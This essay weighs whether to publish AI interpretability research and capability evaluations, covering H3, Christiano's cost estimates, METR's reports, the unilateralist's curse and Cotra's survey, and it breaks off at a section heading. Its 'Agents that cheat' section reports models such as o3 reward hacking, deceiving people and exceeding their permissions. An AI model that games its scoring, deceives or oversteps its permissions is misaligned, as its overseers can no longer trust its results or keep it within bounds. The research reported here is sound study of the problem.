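Training a language model sets billions of numbers, and developers can't tell just by looking at them how the model reaches an answer. If interpretability researchers could work this out, a developer might be able to tell whether a model that behaves well in tests is deceiving its testers. But a developer who understands how a model works is also better placed to make it more capable. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan describe three ways interpretability research could do this. A finding might improve models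 directly, give someone else the idea for an improvement, or lead to tools that speed up ordinary development.

Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that the safety and capability gains from interpretability research rise together. If so, the fact that this research has caused no harm so far may only show that interpretability doesn't work well yet. One commenter on their post compared the problem to quantum mechanics, where the same theory applies to both reactors and bombs.

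### From induction heads to H3

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) introduced H3, a language model design based partly on interpretability work from Anthropic. H3 is the best-known example of a capability improvement inspired by an interpretability finding.

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to compare each token (a word or part of one) with every earlier token. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the comparisons. A state space model instead updates a fixed-size memory as it processes the text, so it needs much less computation for long texts. Before H3, however, state space models predicted text noticeably worse than transformers.

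Anthropic's researchers had found parts of transformers, which they called induction heads, that look for an earlier appearance of the current token and copy whatever came after it. They argued that this ability explains most of a transformer's skill at picking up patterns from the text in front of it. Fu and colleagues therefore tested state space models on two small tasks of this kind. In the first, a marker appears somewhere in a sequence and again at the end, and the model must give the token that followed it the first time. In the second, associative recall, the model is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2".

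Existing state space models did badly, so Fu and colleagues designed a layer with the missing abilities. It combines a short memory, which holds the last few tokens, with a long memory that lasts for the whole sequence:

output = Q × long(short(K) × V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input that the layer learns to compute. In the example, the short memory records that "a" has just appeared, and the inner multiplication then passes the "2" into the long memory. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication passes the "2" out.

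The table gives accuracy on the two tasks and perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| | Marker task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5% | 25% | | |
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
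| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | |

H3 performed almost as well as the transformer, and the hybrid with two attention layers outperformed it. Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

It is less clear how much of this came from the interpretability finding. The last column suggests that the finding did little for the hybrids. Gated State Spaces had scored close to chance on the marker task, but it came within 0.2 points of H3 once it also had two attention layers. The faster generation comes from the fixed-size memory, which older state space models also had. Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to a 2016 paper, so they might have arrived at a similar design without the work on induction heads.

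### Whether H3 was a real cost

A 2023 post on an alignment forum presented H3 as the first real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. One interpretability researcher replied that others had credited interpretability for improvements before, but that as far as he knew none of those improvements had reached the best models. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks lose their advantage once developers train simpler designs with more computing power.

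The two sides were partly using different measures of capability gain. H3 improved state space models, which is a gain if any better model counts, but not much of one if only the most advanced models matter. The researcher who played down H3 also warned against relying on the good record so far. Few improvements last, so one case is weak evidence about the next, and a single improvement that did last could matter a great deal.

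A later survey, *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), rates H3 more highly, describing it as the first model to close most of the gap between state space layers and attention in language modelling. Part of H3's influence did not come from induction heads. The survey traces later hardware-efficient code for state space models to FlashConv, which Fu and colleagues wrote to train H3 faster.

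In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford credits interpretability with a broader range of improvements. He says research on induction heads led to better state space models, including H3 and the later BASED, and he lists other improvements in steering language models and in vision models. He also thinks that careful study of how transformers represent word position helped models handle much longer texts. Potts was defending his field against the charge that it is useless, and he counts much informal analysis as interpretability, so his list probably overstates what the specialised research achieved.

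Potts is more pessimistic about safety, where he says he still has no success story. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed the fault without looking at the model's internals. If Potts is right about both capabilities and safety, interpretability had by 2025 produced capability gains sooner than safety gains. That weakens the assumption that a paper written for safety will mainly help safety, though it doesn't prove that interpretability will do more harm than good in the long run.

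### Who should see a finding

Hobbhahn and Chan think researchers should decide case by case how widely to share interpretability findings, judging how much each one advances alignment compared with capabilities. They think a foundational insight into how networks work should go first to a small number of trusted people. Methods for detecting something inside a model seem less risky to them, and another example of a known phenomenon carries very little risk. Researchers can also choose an option between a private document and a major conference, such as a post on an alignment forum, where more of the readers care about safety.

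They add that a few findings probably account for most of the good and most of the harm. A group that has published five minor papers without trouble has therefore learned little about whether to publish a major one.

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares of MIRI supported more interpretability research and didn't think the field was close to insights that would significantly advance capabilities. But he expected researchers to reach such insights, and to have to stop publishing, before they understood models well enough to prevent a disaster. Instead of publishing, he preferred that they form a network across organisations whose members share freely with one another and commit not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. Unlike MIRI's policy, this would let researchers at other organisations criticise and build on the work.

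It is hard to see how a closed research network would operate across organisations. When asked, one supporter of closed research could only suggest keeping work within a single research group. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, among the most prominent in the field, work for a company that also builds more capable models. Participants in the discussion disagreed about how much this influences what the team studies.

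Others thought secrecy would do too much harm. One commenter replied to Soares that interpretability will advance less through one great insight than through tools that thousands of people use and gradually improve, like software libraries. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant every developer could look inside their models. The objection is that developers may use parts they understand to build more powerful systems they don't understand. An interpretability researcher who wanted most work published argued that choosing what to study matters more than choosing what to publish, because a project whose results would do harm was probably the wrong project.

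### The ratio rule

In another online discussion, a commenter proposed a more precise rule, which is to publish a finding only if its ratio of safety gain to capability gain is higher than the average for all future research. If future research will produce an average of 1 unit of safety progress for every 10 units of capability progress, the rule allows publishing a finding with a ratio of 1 to 4 but not one with a ratio of 1 to 20.

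The rule comes from a picture of AI development as a race between two thresholds. Things go well if safety research reaches its threshold before capabilities reach theirs. A finding that adds 4 units of capability brings the dangerous level 4 units closer, so the world never does the last 4 units of capability research before it. The 0.4 units of safety progress that would have come with them are lost too. The finding itself adds 1 unit of safety, so safety research is 0.6 units further along when capabilities reach their threshold. At 1 to 20, the finding adds 1 unit and loses 2. In general, if s is the safety gain, c the capability gain and r the safety progress that future research makes per unit of capability:

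net safety gain = s − r × c

The finding has to be compared with future research, whose average ratio of safety gain to capability gain is unknown. If safety research speeds up once advanced systems exist, as Bostrom expects, that average might be 1 to 3. Publishing the finding, at 1 to 4, would then lose 1.33 units of safety for the 1 it adds, so it would fail the test.

The rule also assumes that each finding is small. A large one could change what everybody else works on, and if Hobbhahn and Chan are right, large findings matter most. One reply pointed out that when a group with unusually good research speeds up AI progress, it leaves less time for its own future work as well as everyone else's. If the ratio of safety gain to capability gain averages 1 to 10 for the rest of the world but 1 to 5 with the group's work included, a finding at 1 to 8 is better than the first average and worse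 than the second. The same reply noted that progress depends partly on luck. If the average path leads to failure, even an average finding does harm, because it leaves less time for a lucky break.

Someone also has to measure s and c before publication, which is difficult. Anthropic could hardly have predicted H3 from its work on induction heads, and researchers still disagreed afterwards about how much H3 mattered. Researchers under competitive pressure are also likely to overstate the ratio of s to c for their own work. One participant in these debates preferred a simpler policy of choosing safety topics with almost no effect on capabilities, such as detecting hidden triggers planted in a model.

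### Christiano's calculation

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a rough estimate for safety research as a whole. It appears in a comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post by staff of Conjecture, who wanted overwhelming evidence before anyone advanced capabilities for the sake of safety. Christiano agreed that slower AI progress was better, all else equal, but thought the side effects of safety research were minor. He multiplied three quantities:

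- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety as a share of all AI researchers. He used 1 per cent and 10 per cent, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
- B is how much those researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore the side effects of their work, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guessed 10 per cent.
- C is how bad it is to bring capabilities forward by a month, compared with how good it is to bring safety research forward by a month. He guessed 10.

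A month of safety research then brings capabilities forward by A × B months, and the harm is A × B × C times the value of the safety work. With Christiano's figures, the harm is between 1 per cent (0.01 × 0.1 × 10) and 10 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 × 10) of that value. His estimate was nearer 1 per cent, partly because he thought capability research accounted for less than 30 per cent of what brings advanced AI closer. The rest includes better chips and experience with products. He added that avoiding 30 per cent of safety topics would reduce safety progress by much more than 30 per cent, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

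He considered B the most interesting point of disagreement. Many people in AI safety seemed to him to put it at about 1, or even 10 for the best alignment work. With C still at 10, the harm as a share of the value of safety work would be:

| | A = 1% | A = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| B = 1 | 10% | 100% |
| B = 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

In the race between two thresholds, bringing capabilities forward by a month loses only a month of safety research, so C is 1. Christiano chose 10 because he thought the world would also lose a month of other useful preparation, which the race leaves out. With C at 10, the finding at 1 to 4 removes 4 units of safety for the 1 it adds, and a finding would have to do better than 1 to 1 to pass. Safety research as a whole still passes easily on his figures, since a month of it brings capabilities forward by at most a hundredth of a month.

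But a researcher can't use an average for the whole field to decide what to do with one unusual paper. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* adapts the calculation to a single publication, using estimates of how many people would use it for alignment and for capabilities, how much each group would gain, and how the two effects compare in value. Suppose 10 people use a paper for alignment and 100 for capabilities, each makes equal progress, and a unit of capability progress does 10 times as much harm as a unit of alignment progress does good (C = 10). The harm is then 100 times the benefit. If no capability researcher uses the paper, the calculated harm is zero. The author conceded that hard numbers are almost impossible to find, and later endorsed the post less strongly because they had been too new to the field to judge how dangerous a finding might be.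 The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had objected that newcomers greatly overestimate the harm of publishing, and that the worry drives some of them out of the field.

### Where the sign comes back in

Christiano's C counts against publishing only if faster capability progress is bad. In 2023 he believed it was bad, but he thought it had probably been good until around the time of GPT-3, and said he might later decide he had been wrong about 2023 too. He also defended publishing evaluations of what models can do, partly because slower progress now could mean faster progress later. Let p be the probability that faster progress is good. A publisher who thinks the possible benefit and harm are equally large could replace C = 10 with its expected value, 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p. That is 6 at p = 0.2 and zero at p = 0.5. Above 0.5 it is negative, so a capability gain becomes a reason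 to publish.

A publisher can therefore ignore p when a finding has a clear safety gain and almost no capability gain, because a tiny acceleration multiplied by any plausible C is still tiny. The ratio rule also gives a definite answer for other findings, but only by treating capability gains as harmful. It also ignores how soon a good outcome arrives. A finding exactly at the field's average leaves the odds of a good outcome unchanged but makes that outcome come sooner, which someone who cares mainly about people alive today would count as a benefit.

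In the worked decision, the training method has no particular safety gain, so it fails the ratio rule at every value of p. Suppose the method also makes models easier to inspect, which adds 10 units whether faster progress is good or bad. The expected value of publishing becomes 200p − 88, and the break-even point falls from 0.49 to 0.44. If the laboratory judges the method's ratio to be 1 to 4, it should publish under the rule even at p = 0.2, where the expected value is −48. The rule and the formula can lead to such different decisions because p may be low for reasons that have little to do with safety research. For example, a laboratory might think faster progress is bad mainly because governments adapt slowly, and models that are easier to inspect would help only a little with that.

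## Capability evaluations in 2023: acting on a best estimate and a vote

In 2023 ARC Evals (later METR), a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, was testing whether language models could act on their own well enough to be dangerous. The team worked mostly on agents, which are programs that give a language model a goal and let it plan, use software tools and respond to the results over many steps. Anyone who wanted to build a better agent could learn from the tests, so the team had to decide how much to publish.

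At first it published little. Around 1 August it released a report on its work with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, but left out the transcripts, the design of the agents and any details of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. For each task it gave only the number of agents that had succeeded, which made it harder for developers to compete over whose model scored best.

Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, thought the team should eventually publish much more, and in July he wrote an online post at its request to explain why. He put rough numbers on the benefits and drawbacks of publishing and applied the rule of acting on a best estimate, favouring the option with the greater estimated net benefit.

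### Time now and time later

Christiano thought that speeding up agents in 2023 would slow progress down later. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, they would leave many cheap improvements unused, which is called an overhang. Once agents began to make money, investment would rise and developers would quickly make all those improvements, possibly when the underlying models were already dangerous. Making some of the improvements early would leave fewer for that rush.

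He guessed that making AI progress one day faster through better agents would give back half a day later, and he had some sympathy for estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that a later day is worth about twice as much as a day now. By then researchers will be able to study systems close to the dangerous ones, and governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. If g is the share of a day that comes back, and w is what a later day is worth compared with a day now, then:

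net effect = −1 + g × w

| Share of a day that comes back (g) | Later day worth the same (w = 1) | Worth twice as much (w = 2) | Worth four times as much (w = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

By Christiano's own figures, the loss and the gain are equal, so a small error in either could make the net effect good or bad. He said he was ambivalent, but he tentatively guessed that better agents helped on balance, partly because he thought they were a safe way to build AI. He still strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up their development for the sake of safety.

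The value of g can be positive for some kinds of progress only if it is negative for others. Bringing every kind forward by a day would bring advanced AI forward by exactly a day, so g must average zero across all of them. Christiano expected g to be positive for most software, where extra money can quickly make up for past neglect, and well below zero for better chips.

The training method in the worked decision is software, but he thought the effect was stronger for agents than for methods that make language models more efficient. Suppose that g is 0.25 and w is 2, and that the original figures of 100 and −100 ignored any later slowdown. If faster progress is bad, the slowdown removes half the harm, leaving −50. If faster progress is good because the benefits arrive sooner, the slowdown removes a quarter of the gain, leaving +75. Adding the 2 units for scrutiny and use gives +77 and −48,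 and the break-even value of p falls from 0.49 to 0.38. If g were 0.5, publishing would be slightly better than not publishing even if faster progress were certainly bad.

There is little evidence for any particular value of g. In another discussion in 2023, a researcher at AI Impacts described preliminary work on past advances in AI and other technologies. Large advances seemed to have no effect on the speed of later progress, which would make g zero. But the data were limited and the statistics informal, and the researcher still thought Christiano was probably right.

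Recent findings about Anthropic also count somewhat against him. Later progress slows only if something holds it back, such as a shortage of chips or of easy improvements. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in either conclusion. Nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have moved in 2026 if the field had gone more slowly in 2023, so these findings don't test g directly. But if AI does a growing share of the research,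 an early gain may lead to further gains.

Christiano had considered this, and thought that AI doing research would make lost time harder to win back but later time more valuable, and that these effects cancel. For example, g might fall to 0.25 while w rises to 4, and the net effect would still be zero. The effects cancel only if AI speeds up safety research about as much as capability research. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that it will, since a model that games its measures may hinder safety research more, because success there is harder to measure.

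### What better information is worth

Christiano later said he should have opened his post with a different argument, that people benefit from knowing what AI can do. Developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on security and other precautions. They may also wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments act when they see dangerous capabilities, and clear measurements make reckless policies harder to defend. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of per cent.

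He expected the same information to do much less to speed up AI progress. The people trying hardest to advance AI already had a good sense of what their models could do, and they were running short of chips, money and trained staff, so persuading more people to join them would help only a little. Progress had come mainly from scale and efficiency, which don't require detailed knowledge of a model's strengths. Some ideas were also too obvious to suppress. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently found that it did better when it reasoned in steps.

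Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing this information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration. Suppose the laboratory in the worked decision publishes an evaluation of its model and keeps the training method private. If the evaluation causes a tenth of the acceleration, its effect on speed is worth +10 or −10. At five times the harm, the benefit of better understanding is worth 50. The expected value of publishing is then 20p + 40, which is positive at every value of p. The value of p would affect the decision only if Christiano had overstated the benefit at least fivefold.

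Christiano had helped to start ARC Evals, and he acknowledged that it might look suspicious for every consideration to favour its work. He explained that he had supported the project because he already held these views. That accounts for the pattern, but a founder is still poorly placed to estimate a project's value. Staff at Conjecture, replying to him elsewhere, said that raising awareness of AI risk had sometimes backfired, because people who took AI seriously set out to build it faster. Some philosophers would also deny that guesses this rough can justify any single number.

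Christiano disagreed that a cautious team should keep its results private until it was sure. He argued that "there is no default 'safe' option", because limiting what the public understands could itself have catastrophic consequences. His reasoning counts equally against publishing by default.

### Agents that cheat

Christiano's argument depended partly on his prediction that agents were likely to reach human-level usefulness before anyone saw a serious form of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task. Agents in 2023 took small steps that a person could read and would probably approve of. If developers made AI more capable by arranging such steps well, the models themselves would not need to be as powerful, and people could follow what the whole system was doing.

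One commenter disagreed at the time. They expected developers to train agents end to end on complicated tasks and to reward results rather than individual steps, which would give agents an incentive to find shortcuts. DeepSeek later trained R1 in a similar way, by rewarding correct final answers.

By June 2025 METR was often finding that models took shortcuts. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its runs on one large set of tasks and in roughly 30 per cent on another set, where it could read the whole scoring program. METR asked o3 ten times whether a plan to cheat in this way respected the user's wishes, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. Even when the task was supposed to help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

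The problem remained in 2026, when agents were far more useful. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the agents they used internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that these agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. But on tasks that take people more than eight hours, agents cheated in at least 16 per cent of the runs that looked successful. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions.

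Christiano's prediction therefore seems to have failed, although that depends on what counts as serious. In 2025 METR considered the cheating fairly harmless, because the models openly described what they were doing and the results usually failed in obvious ways. A year later it still knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside an artificial test. But agents began cheating before they reached human-level usefulness, and they cheat most on the difficult work that people would most want to rely on them for.

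This weakens the claim that better agents make AI safer, which is one reason not to mind if evaluations speed up their development. The argument from understanding doesn't depend on that claim. If anything, the cheating supports that argument, because much of what outsiders know about the problem comes from evaluations that METR published. Those reports included full transcripts, which ARC Evals had held back in 2023.

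Cheating also makes the measurements less reliable. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long humans need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. Counting the runs with cheating as failures gave 11.3 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust, and it relied partly on other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

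### What METR published and who used it

METR ended up close to the policy Christiano had wanted. Its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models from March 2023 to September 2026, all but one from August 2024 or later. Developers cooperated on 12 of the reports. The other three covered Chinese models, which METR tested without their makers' involvement.

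METR has used its measurements much as Christiano hoped. In 2025, METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low-risk partly because its time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. The following May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research and found that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that Anthropic relied on a staff survey, although earlier METR studies had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

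The time horizons have also reached a much wider audience. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released three years later. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project called METR's tasks the best available benchmark for predicting very capable AI. Witkin also quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who described the graph as many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal.

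Investors are among those people. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reproduced METR's graph and told its readers to imagine an hour of autonomous work growing into weeks, months or years. Critics of publishing evaluations had feared that good measurements would attract money and speed up the field. A newsletter is weak evidence that this happened. The companies that spend most on AI have their own measurements, and nobody has estimated how much AI spending the graph caused.

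A more serious problem is that Christiano was estimating the value of accurate information, which METR's graph may not provide. Witkin thinks we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and METR compared the models with a small and biased sample of people. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus describes the alarm over a new version of the graph in 2026 and objects that a system which succeeds half the time is not reliable. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, and Lee quotes a METR researcher pleading with readers to believe that the measurement is "extremely noisy". If the graph leads people to overestimate AI's capabilities, they may invest more in AI and understand it less well.

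It is not obvious that secrecy would have left them better informed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI to argue that the time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam could say little about Anthropic because it had not released comparable data. When flawed measurements are public, critics can at least respond with better ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors), thezvi reports that many people came to expect advanced AI sooner when METR published its findings about Anthropic. They had to take METR's word for much of this because Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence.

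It is harder to say whether better information produced better policy. Christiano expected such information to be a very important influence on governments unless a dramatic accident came first. In 2026 AI agents carried out several hacking attacks, and The Indian Express links Anthropic's call for a slowdown to them. The case for measurement may have been right, but incidents had some of the influence that Christiano expected measurements to have.

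### The unilateralist's curse

Christiano accepted one limit on acting on a best estimate, which is that a small group should not act alone against what most informed people think. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why. Suppose that ten laboratories have the same finding, that publishing it would do harm, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be good. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35 per cent. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore 65 per cent. In general, if N actors each have a chance e of making this mistake:

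chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − e)^N

With 20 laboratories it is 88 per cent. This can happen even if none of them is selfish, reckless or biased, because the laboratory with the highest estimate decides whether to publish, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Bidders at auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the one who most overestimated what the object is worth.

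One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples is a magazine's publication of how a hydrogen bomb works. Until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know this, and each kept it secret. Staff at the magazine, the *Progressive*, believed this secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and printed it.

The curse also works in reverse. If ten people must all agree to publish a good paper, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65 per cent chance that somebody blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto that five countries hold in the United Nations Security Council. Publication often involves both problems, because any laboratory with a finding can release it, but a paper may need approval from several managers, lawyers or colleagues inside the laboratory. Outside evaluators face vetoes too. OpenAI's staff had to approve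 METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR understood the review as a check for trade secrets and says it changed no conclusions because of the review.

Internal vetoes can offset the unilateralist's curse when many laboratories have the same finding. Suppose ten laboratories each require three independent approvals, and each reviewer makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time. A harmful paper has a 0.1 per cent chance of passing all three reviewers at any one laboratory, so the chance that at least one of the ten publishes it is about 1 per cent. At least one laboratory will still almost certainly publish a good paper. But if only one laboratory has the finding, its reviewers will block a good paper 27 per cent of the time.

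Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which says that people in such situations should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the bias. They can talk to one another, defer to an existing institution or hold a majority vote. If a vote isn't possible, they can imagine how one would turn out. Someone who can't consult anyone can also assume they are the most optimistic of the group and ask whether publishing would still look right.

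That last adjustment can be large. Suppose five laboratories have the training method from the worked decision. All start at p = 0.5, and each sees separate evidence that is right 60 per cent of the time. A laboratory with favourable evidence arrives at p = 0.6 and expects to gain 22 units by publishing. But if its decision matters only when the other four hold back, it should assume their evidence was unfavourable. Combining all five pieces of evidence gives p = 0.23 and an expected loss of 52 units from publishing.

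One objection is that much of what we now regard as progress came from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues' answer to the objection is that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars were so deferential that the curse may have corrected a worse bias. Modern science rewards being first and original, so scientists probably need less encouragement to act alone.

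### Cotra's survey

In July 2023 Christiano guessed that most AI safety researchers would support sharing information about capabilities in a hypothetical vote. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, soon asked some of them for their views. She wanted to fund researchers to build better measurements of what language models and agents can do. She expected this to bring superhuman AI somewhat closer, but thought the benefits outweighed that harm. She wanted to know whether she would be falling for the unilateralist's curse.

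In September she wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. She sent them a page on the risks and benefits, and they could read a longer description of the projects she might fund. She asked whether going ahead would be positive or negative, leaving aside what else she could do with her time.

| Reply | Number of people |
|---|---|
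| Positive or leaning positive | 25 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |
| Did not reply | 17 |

By this count, 29 of the 30 people who replied would not have voted to stop Cotra. Their first reactions were more mixed, with 16 liking the idea and 11 feeling torn. She went ahead with two funding programmes.

Oliver Habryka's reply leaned positive, but he would have objected if the money had paid for a $5 million training run on a large variety of games, which he thought would advance the most capable agents. Nate Soares of MIRI had no idea whether the programme would help. He worried that evaluations would give a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do once they found something dangerous. His second point also challenges Christiano's estimate, because information reduces risk only if somebody can act on it.

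One commenter thought an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had considerable influence over funding in the field, chose whom to ask, and began her message by saying she wanted to launch the programme. The replies were not anonymous, so people who might need a grant from her employer had to tell her whether they disliked her plan. She was also married to Christiano, which was why ARC Evals could not apply for the money. She disclosed this, and she tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people close to MIRI.

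The 17 people who didn't reply could not have reversed the result on their own. Even if all of them had been opposed, 25 of 47 would still be a small majority. Asking different people or letting them reply anonymously might have changed the result, though the margin was so wide that either would have had to make a large difference. We can't tell from the margin or from Cotra's efforts at balance how candid the replies were.

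The choice of voters can also bias the result. Bostrom and colleagues start from a vote among everyone who could take the action, but note that this may leave out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the action would do harm. A vote among AI laboratories would have this problem, since people who think faster progress is bad are less likely to found one. Cotra's voters were probably skewed the other way, towards people worried about acceleration, which makes their approval more impressive. But neither group represents the billions of people whom faster AI progress would affect.

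### When a vote adds information

A vote removes the advantage that the curse gives to the most optimistic actor. It can also lead to better decisions than any single voter would make alone, if each voter is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent. To estimate the benefit, suppose the same five laboratories each have separate evidence that is right 60 per cent of the time, and each follows its own evidence.

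| How the decision is made | Chance of publishing if faster progress is good | Chance of publishing if it is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can publish | 99% | 92% | 5.3 |
| One laboratory decides for all | 60% | 40% | 11 |
| The majority decides | 68% | 32% | 19.3 |
| Any one of the five can veto | 8% | 1% | 3.5 |

Majority voting does best by a wide margin. A veto does worst here because it prevents nearly all the benefit along with nearly all the harm. With 101 voters of the same quality, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

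The advantage disappears if the voters all rely on the same evidence, because they then all vote the same way and are right 60 per cent of the time. The expected value is 11 units whether any one laboratory can publish, any one can veto or the majority decides, the same as if one laboratory decided alone. Separate evidence doesn't help either if it is no better than a coin toss. A majority vote is then worth 1 unit, less than the 2 units from publishing without a vote.

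This seriously limits what a survey like Cotra's can establish. Of the 30 people who replied, 25 rated themselves at least 4 out of 5 for having a view of their own, and some of them probably knew things that others didn't, such as how companies react to a bad test result. But people who think for themselves can still make the same mistake if they have read the same arguments and nobody has seen how faster progress turns out. The respondents also answered after reading Cotra's summary of the risks and benefits, which would tend to make their answers more alike.

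A vote is more useful for the parts of the question that voters have relevant experience of. People with different jobs can say whether regulators read evaluations, whether investors respond to them and whether rivals could use the details, and pooling their answers should reduce error. Nobody has comparable experience of whether developing advanced AI sooner is good or bad overall. If 30 people all put p at 0.5 because they can't tell, the laboratory learns that its doubt is widely shared, but the expected value of publishing the training method is still 2.

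## The cluelessness argument: when no estimate is justified

Acting on a best estimate and taking a vote both require people to put a number on p, the credence that faster progress is good. Some philosophers think nobody can justify such a number for a question this large. They call this cluelessness, which means having no justified view on whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than the alternative's.

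### Effects that cancel

James Lenman raised the problem in a 2000 paper against consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, he argues that many acts affect which people later exist and that the effects of those people's lives spread indefinitely, so people can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences.

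In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves gives the example of helping an old woman across a road. This delays the two of them, and everyone they pass, by a few seconds, which is enough to change which child some couple conceives that day. Everything that child goes on to do is a consequence of the help. These effects don't fade with time, because each generation contains more people whose existence depended on that moment. The actual effects don't cancel out either. If an act has 10,000 later effects, each worth +1 or −1 at random, the total will typically be about 80 away from zero, and four times as many effects would double that distance.

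Greaves responds by comparing the acts' expected value instead of their actual results. Helping the woman might lead to the birth of a dictator, but not helping her might too, just as plausibly. If both possibilities deserve equal credence, they cancel out, and the benefit to the woman determines which act has the higher expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and does not think it is a problem. A forum post that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, also argues that high stakes we cannot foresee do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value.

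The answer relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give two possibilities equal credence when they have no more evidence for one than for the other. Lenman rejected the principle, as many philosophers do, because its results depend on how one lists the possibilities. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could give red a credence of one half (red or not red) or one tenth (red or one of nine other colours). Greaves replies that only the unrestricted principle fails. She argues that medical statistics depends on some version of it, and that the two stories about the dictator match so exactly that equal credence is clearly right. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between simple and other cases, and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks.

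### Reasons that can't be weighed

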